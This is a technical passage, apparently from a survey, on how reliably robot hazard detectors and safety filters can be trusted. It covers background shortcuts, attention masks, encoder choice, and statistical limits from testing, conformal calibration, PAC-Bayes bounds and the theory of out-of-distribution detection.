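A detector that flags every dark table would get 60 of the 1,000 lentil attempts wrong. If each of these counts about 13 times as much as any other attempt, the table no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. JTT would find the 60 attempts without any information about tables. But calculating the weight of 13 requires knowing how many attempts of each kind happened at each table. Without those counts, the engineers would have to guess the weight or compare several weights on labelled test groups. *Discovering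 Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT among the methods that need group labels for validation.

The same difficulty affects published comparisons. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even the methods that train without group labels use worst-group accuracy to choose the final model. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) instead uses worst-class accuracy, which is the lower of the accuracies on the two classes and requires no group labels. Worst-class accuracy would not reveal the dark-table detector's failure, because the detector scores 90% on it but misses every spill at the pale table.

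Methods that don't use group labels can still help. *SAGE* lists a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds for one such method, DISC, close to that of group DRO. Another, LfF, gives more weight to training examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 79.1% for LfF, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training. When every training bird had the matching background, which left LfF no exceptions to emphasise, its score fell to 61.5% and that of ordinary training to 46.4%.

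Success on Waterbirds is also weak evidence that a method will work on a robot. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that many methods, including plain resampling, do well on Waterbirds but struggle on datasets about people, and suggests that correlations with the background may be easier to remove. Some rankings combine results from different experiments. For example, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes competing methods' scores from their original papers where possible.

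### Masking irrelevant regions

Another approach is to direct the network towards the parts of the image that matter. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) do this for robot policies in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*. People mark the relevant objects in the first frame of a video, and software carries the marks through the remaining frames. A small network learns to predict the resulting masks from the images and the instruction. The mask values are near 1 for the robot and the objects it must handle, and near 0 elsewhere.

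While the policy learns a new task, an extra term in the loss compares its attention with the mask:

L = L_action + λ × ‖a/Σa − w/Σw‖²

Here a lists the policy's attention to each image patch, w lists the mask's value for each patch, and λ sets how much the comparison counts. If the two terms push the policy's parameters in conflicting directions, the method removes the conflicting part of the attention term. It did so in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and training became unstable without this correction. At run time, the policy receives the whole image and no mask.

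The tests added irrelevant objects to the scene or, in one real task, opened a cabinet door that had always been closed in training. These are average success rates for the π0.5 policy over eight simulated and five real tasks:

| Training | Simulation, familiar | Simulation, altered | Real arm, familiar | Real arm, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 41% | 60% | 27% |
| With masks | 88% | 71% | 69% | 53% |

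The improvement on the real arm is substantial, and each average comes from 150 attempts. Sun and colleagues attribute it to less shortcut learning. But the added objects were not linked to any particular action in training, so the policy may just have become harder to distract.

For a hazard detector, a mask could remove the hazard. A mask for the lentil task would include the arm, the bag and the shelf, but not the drinking glass near the arm's elbow. A policy can usually finish its task while ignoring the glass, but a detector must respond when the glass falls. Passing the whole image to the network at run time helps only partly, because the network has already learned to give that region little weight. Sun and colleagues say their method may fail when it is unclear what is relevant or when objects are heavily hidden. Both conditions are common in accidents.

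Engineers could draw a wider mask that includes everything the arm can reach, but it would also include most of the table. A safer arrangement would use a masked detector for spills and a second, unmasked detector for hazards that nobody had marked. The second detector could still rely on the background, so its alarms would need separate testing.

### Choosing a pretrained encoder

A pretrained encoder might make these remedies less necessary if its features already separate objects from backgrounds. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that DINOv2 and two other pretrained models did not seem to pick up the background cue in Waterbirds at all, but offers no explanation. This is encouraging, though large models may succeed partly because they have already trained on similar images. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites 2025 work that calls their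 apparent ability to generalise an "illusion" caused by such overlap.

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, compared encoders in hazard detectors by building latent safety filters on five sets of pretrained features. Two sets came from DINOv2, one with the features of every image patch and the other with a single summary vector for the whole image. Each filter either kept its encoder frozen or fine-tuned it during training. The table gives the average number of safety violations per episode in three simulated tasks, with results for frozen encoders first and fine-tuned encoders second.

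| Encoder | Humanoid placing an apple | Car seen from above | Vehicle with its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, summary vector | 1.28, 0.42 | 4.96, 0.60 | 48.6, 30.7 |
| DINOv2, all patches | 3.52, 4.62 | 9.80, 2.58 | 57.7, 35.8 |
| VC-1 | 4.76, 1.74 | 8.92, 7.26 | 53.5, 19.4 |
| R3M | 1.88, 0.44 | 8.44, 7.90 | 73.4, 48.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.40, 5.30 | 8.76, 5.50 | 54.8, 19.7 |
| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.1 |

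Fine-tuning reduced violations in 14 of these 15 comparisons. In the overhead car task, four of the five frozen encoders produced filters that were worse than no filter. The DINOv2 summary vector gave the most consistent results. The patch features often produced a good failure classifier ℓ but never the safest filter. A good score for ℓ therefore doesn't guarantee that the filter built on it will prevent failures.

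The filter sometimes reduced violations by keeping the robot from completing its task. The vehicle with an onboard camera always reached its goal without a filter, but only 26% of the time with a filter that used the fine-tuned DINOv2 summary vector. Fine-tuning also changes the features that the world model learned to predict, so unless engineers retrain the world model, the filter has to judge proposed actions without its predictions.

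Tabbara and colleagues found which encoders helped filters avoid collisions, but they did not test new backgrounds, so their results don't show which encoders reduced reliance on the background. Fine-tuning an encoder could increase that reliance if most of the recorded spills happened at the dark table. Balanced recordings are therefore more important when the encoder is fine-tuned.

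## How much trust can testing and calibration justify?

A test can justify a numerical limit on a detector's miss rate, but only for hazards drawn from the same mix as those in the test. The limit is usually loose because there are few failures to test on. Statistical calibration depends on a similar assumption, and many calibrated thresholds limit false alarms rather than missed hazards.

### A test without misses

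Suppose the lentil detector flags all 60 spills in a test. A detector that misses an occasional spill could also do this by luck. If the true miss rate is m and the spills are independent, the probability of flagging all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect result satisfies

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The detector flagged all 60 spills, so the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 4.9% of spills. A single miss would have raised that limit to 7.7%. When a detector flags all n failures in a large test, the limit is close to 3/n, so a claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000 failures, all flagged.

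The engineers have to fix the detector and its threshold before the test, and the failures have to be independent, so 300 frames of one spill count as one failure. If the engineers staged the 60 spills in 12 sessions, and the spills within each session were nearly identical, they would count as closer to 12 failures, which gives a limit of 22%.

The formula also assumes that future failures come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The next table groups the 60 spills by the physical table where they happened.

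| Surface | Spills flagged | Limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dark table | 54 of 54 | 5.4% |
| Pale table | 6 of 6 | 39% |
| Marble counter | None tested | 100% |
| All tests | 60 of 60 | 4.9% |

The 4.9% bound holds if nine in ten future spills happen at the dark table and the rest at the pale one. If the robot moves to a kitchen with only pale tables, only six of the 60 tests are relevant, and if the tables are marble, none are. A detector that recognises lentils only on matt surfaces would pass all 60 tests and could miss every spill on polished marble. Testing more spills at the old tables would tighten the bound without providing any evidence about marble.

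### Failures of a kind nobody has logged

The 60 spills also provide no evidence about falling glasses. Engineers can still use the Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If 14 of 200 logged failures are each the only one of their kind, the estimate is 14/200, or 7%.

If we remove one of the 200 failures from the log and treat it as the next one to happen, its kind is absent from the other 199 only if it was the sole example. This is true for 14 of the 200 failures.

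The estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from a fixed mix of kinds. Staged failures don't meet this assumption, because the engineers chose what to stage. A log from another kitchen doesn't either, because different things break there. The log must also be complete, because a failure that nobody noticed is more likely than most to be of an unusual kind. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort the failures. If they split "spill" into tilted bags, torn seams and slipped grips, more failures may become the only one of their kind, which would raise the estimate.

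With only 14 such failures, chance could easily shift the estimate by a few percentage points. Even an estimate of zero wouldn't rule out new kinds of failure, because a kind that makes up one failure in 1,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from a log of 200 failures.

If 7% of failures are unfamiliar and the detector misses all of them, along with 4.9% of familiar failures, its overall miss rate is 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.049, or about 12%. The detector may catch some unfamiliar failures, but the test of 60 spills provides no evidence that it will.

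### When nearly every frame is safe

False alarms limit how cautious a detector can be. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows a hazard, and the detector has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. A million frames contain 100 hazards, of which it flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe frames. Only about 1% of these 10,094 alarms are real. At ten frames a second, the detector would flag a safe frame every ten seconds on average.

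An operator who can't tolerate this will raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more hazards. The next table shows this effect for a hypothetical detector with an AUROC of 0.998. Its scores follow two equally wide bell curves, one for safe frames and one for hazards.

| False alarm rate | Recall | False alarms per million frames | Real alarms per million frames | Share of alarms that are real |
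|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 9,999 | 95 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 1,000 | 81 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 37% |
| 0.001% | 38% | 10 | 38 | 79% |

When this detector is set so that half of its alarms are real, it misses nearly half of the hazards. A test set in which half the frames show a hazard would hide this problem, because about 99% of the detector's alarms would be real at the 1% setting.

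Requiring several flagged frames in a row helps filter out brief, unrelated false alarms, such as those caused by a passing shadow. It doesn't help if the detector responds to the dark table, which stays in view for the whole lift. Reliance on the background can therefore also lower recall in scenes where it causes false alarms, because the operator will raise the threshold to silence them.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

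Conformal prediction sets the threshold by a rule instead of by the operator's judgement. Suppose the engineers record 99 successful lifts, note the highest danger score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these. If the next successful lift comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm on that lift is at most 5%.

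This calculation uses no failed lifts. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, and the alarm would then catch about 5% of spills. Xu and colleagues offer this kind of guarantee for FAIL-Detect, as do Seo and colleagues for UNISafe. Both groups set their thresholds using only successful or familiar runs.

Such calibration can reveal little about failures, as a test on a simulated two-armed robot shows. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) used successful demonstrations to set limits on a policy's actions. The conformal limits on joint commands covered 97.9% of held-out data, more than the 95% target. Gupta also set a speed limit for each joint at the 99th percentile of changes between successive actions. The policy failed in 19 of 50 episodes, but the number of speed violations predicted those failures with an AUROC of only 0.52. The share of actions that reversed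 direction predicted them with an AUROC of 0.91. The speed limits described normal motion reasonably well, but the policy mostly failed by making wrong movements at normal speeds.

A changed scene can also push the false alarm rate above its limit, as it did in the towel tests with FAIL-Detect. Recalibration like SAFECAST's doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

To limit misses, engineers have to calibrate on failures. With 59 recorded spills, they could set the threshold at the third-lowest spill score and flag anything at or above it. A new spill from the same distribution would then have at most a 3 in 60 (5%) chance of scoring below the threshold and being missed. This guarantee doesn't limit the false alarm rate.

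### Guarantees for a trained failure predictor

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 59 spills that the engineers might have recorded. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) points out that a particular calibration set can produce a threshold with a higher error rate than promised. In the spill example, about 43% of calibration sets would give a threshold with a true miss rate above 5%.

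Farid and colleagues say it is hard to reduce the share of bad outcomes in conformal prediction. But when the detector is already fixed, the engineers can reduce it by lowering the threshold. If they set the threshold at the lowest of the 59 spill scores, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, as in the zero-miss calculation. Lowering the threshold also causes more false alarms.

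The paper's own method provides a guarantee for the predictor that comes out of training. It uses PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a probability distribution over networks. The engineers first choose a distribution P₀ over network weights using separate data. They then train on N environments, such as N arrangements of obstacles, to get a new distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

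expected error ≤ training error + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P from P₀. With N = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the square root is at least 0.022, so the formula can't certify an error rate below 2.2%, even if the predictor makes no errors in training.

The researchers trained failure predictors in simulation for a drone avoiding obstacles and a robot arm grasping mugs, then tested them on hardware. The next table gives error rates, meaning the share of all runs in which the predictor missed a failure or raised a false alarm.

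| Task | Runs that fail | Guaranteed limit on errors | Errors in simulation | Errors on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

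The limits are close to the simulated error rates, which is impressive for a guarantee about neural networks. But a limit on total errors can allow many missed failures. With the best arm policy, a predictor could miss 70% of failures and still meet the 8.7% limit if it raised no false alarms.

Farid and colleagues show that minimising total error can favour a predictor that never raises an alarm. In their example, the robot observes a number o between −1 and 1, and an unseen disturbance ε has the same range. The run fails if o + ε is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. No observation makes failure more likely than success, so the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm, however much data it has. Farid and colleagues therefore derive separate limits on the miss rate and the false alarm rate. How tight these limits are depends on the number of examples of the rarer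 outcome as well as the total number of runs.

The drone predictor missed none of the 11 failures on hardware, which by the zero-miss formula is compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%. The test also couldn't reveal reliance on a visual background, because the predictor received artificial depth images generated from measured obstacle positions. The arm used a real camera, and its predictor missed one failure with each of the two weaker policies. With the middle policy, the error rate on hardware was 13.3%, slightly above the 13.0% limit. The paper suggests the small number of trials and differences between simulated and real images as possible reasons. The guarantee covered only the simulated distribution.

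The guarantee holds only if the robot's future environments come from the training distribution, and the paper leaves other environments to future work. It also describes very reliable policies as an unsolved case. If a policy fails once in 1,000 attempts, collecting the 3,000 failures needed to certify a miss rate under 0.1% would take about three million attempts.

### When novelty detection is learnable at all

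Novelty detection also has theoretical limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when familiar data alone are enough to learn a novelty detector. They call the task learnable if a single training method, given enough familiar data, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

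They prove that no method can do this for all possible pairs. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can be familiar or novel. Suppose the bag hides the place where the glass stood. The image looks the same whether or not the glass has fallen, so whether it is better to flag the image depends on how often glasses fall, which can't be learned from the familiar recordings.

Even without the overlap, the common neural network detectors that the paper analyses can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are far too many possible images for recordings to cover. If novel inputs lie at least some fixed distance from all familiar ones, then under further conditions a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples is consistent, meaning that its error approaches the lowest achievable. Fang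 and colleagues leave open whether detectors can learn to recognise novel inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. A longer treatment, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), adapts the theory to commonly used evaluation metrics and again proves several impossibility results.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary with the familiar distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, because any finite set of recordings leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be familiar or novel. They show that detection becomes learnable with an added assumption, such as a minimum distance τ between familiar and novel inputs, or a limit on how abruptly the probability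 density of either kind can change.

If τ is known, a detector that accepts an input only when it lies within τ of a recorded example will never accept a novel one. Its false alarms decrease as recordings fill the gaps. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, a fixed number of recordings is always enough, but that number can be enormous in high dimensions. A grid with ten steps along each axis has 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions, and a world model's latent state can have hundreds of dimensions.

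These theorems are about detecting new scenes, not dangerous ones, so a detector that satisfies them may still flag every successful lift on marble if marble is new to it. The closed bag on a lit hob may be closer than τ to a harmless recorded scene, which would violate the assumption behind the guarantee.

### Data that keep shifting

Some calibration methods adjust while the robot is running. As described earlier, Cao and Bansal widen a safety filter's search radius when the world model's prediction errors exceed it, and narrow it when they don't. The underlying method, adaptive conformal inference, comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about how the data arise. Over T steps, the share of errors outside the radius differs from the chosen share α by at most

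(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

where λ is the size of each adjustment. In the hardware tests, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so the difference was at most 17/T. At 15 steps a second, it takes nearly two minutes for this to fall to one percentage point. The guarantee is also an average over time. Errors may exceed the radius on a fifth of the steps, and those steps could include the whole of an accident that lasts one second.

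The filter also caps the radius, and the guarantee for this capped version again depends on an assumption about the data. New runs must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that their order carries no information. With the hardware settings, the guarantee is that in at least 75% of runs, the world model's errors exceed the radius on no more than 45% of the steps, plus the 17/T. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can itself violate the assumption, because its recovery actions may be absent from the calibration runs. The theorem does not limit how often the robot fails, and they also state that the method provides no formal guarantee of safety.

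Engineers could apply the same kind of adjustment to an alarm threshold, lowering it after each missed hazard. But a robot can measure its prediction error at every step, whereas someone would have to notice and report each missed hazard. The threshold would also change too late to flag the hazard that prompted the change.
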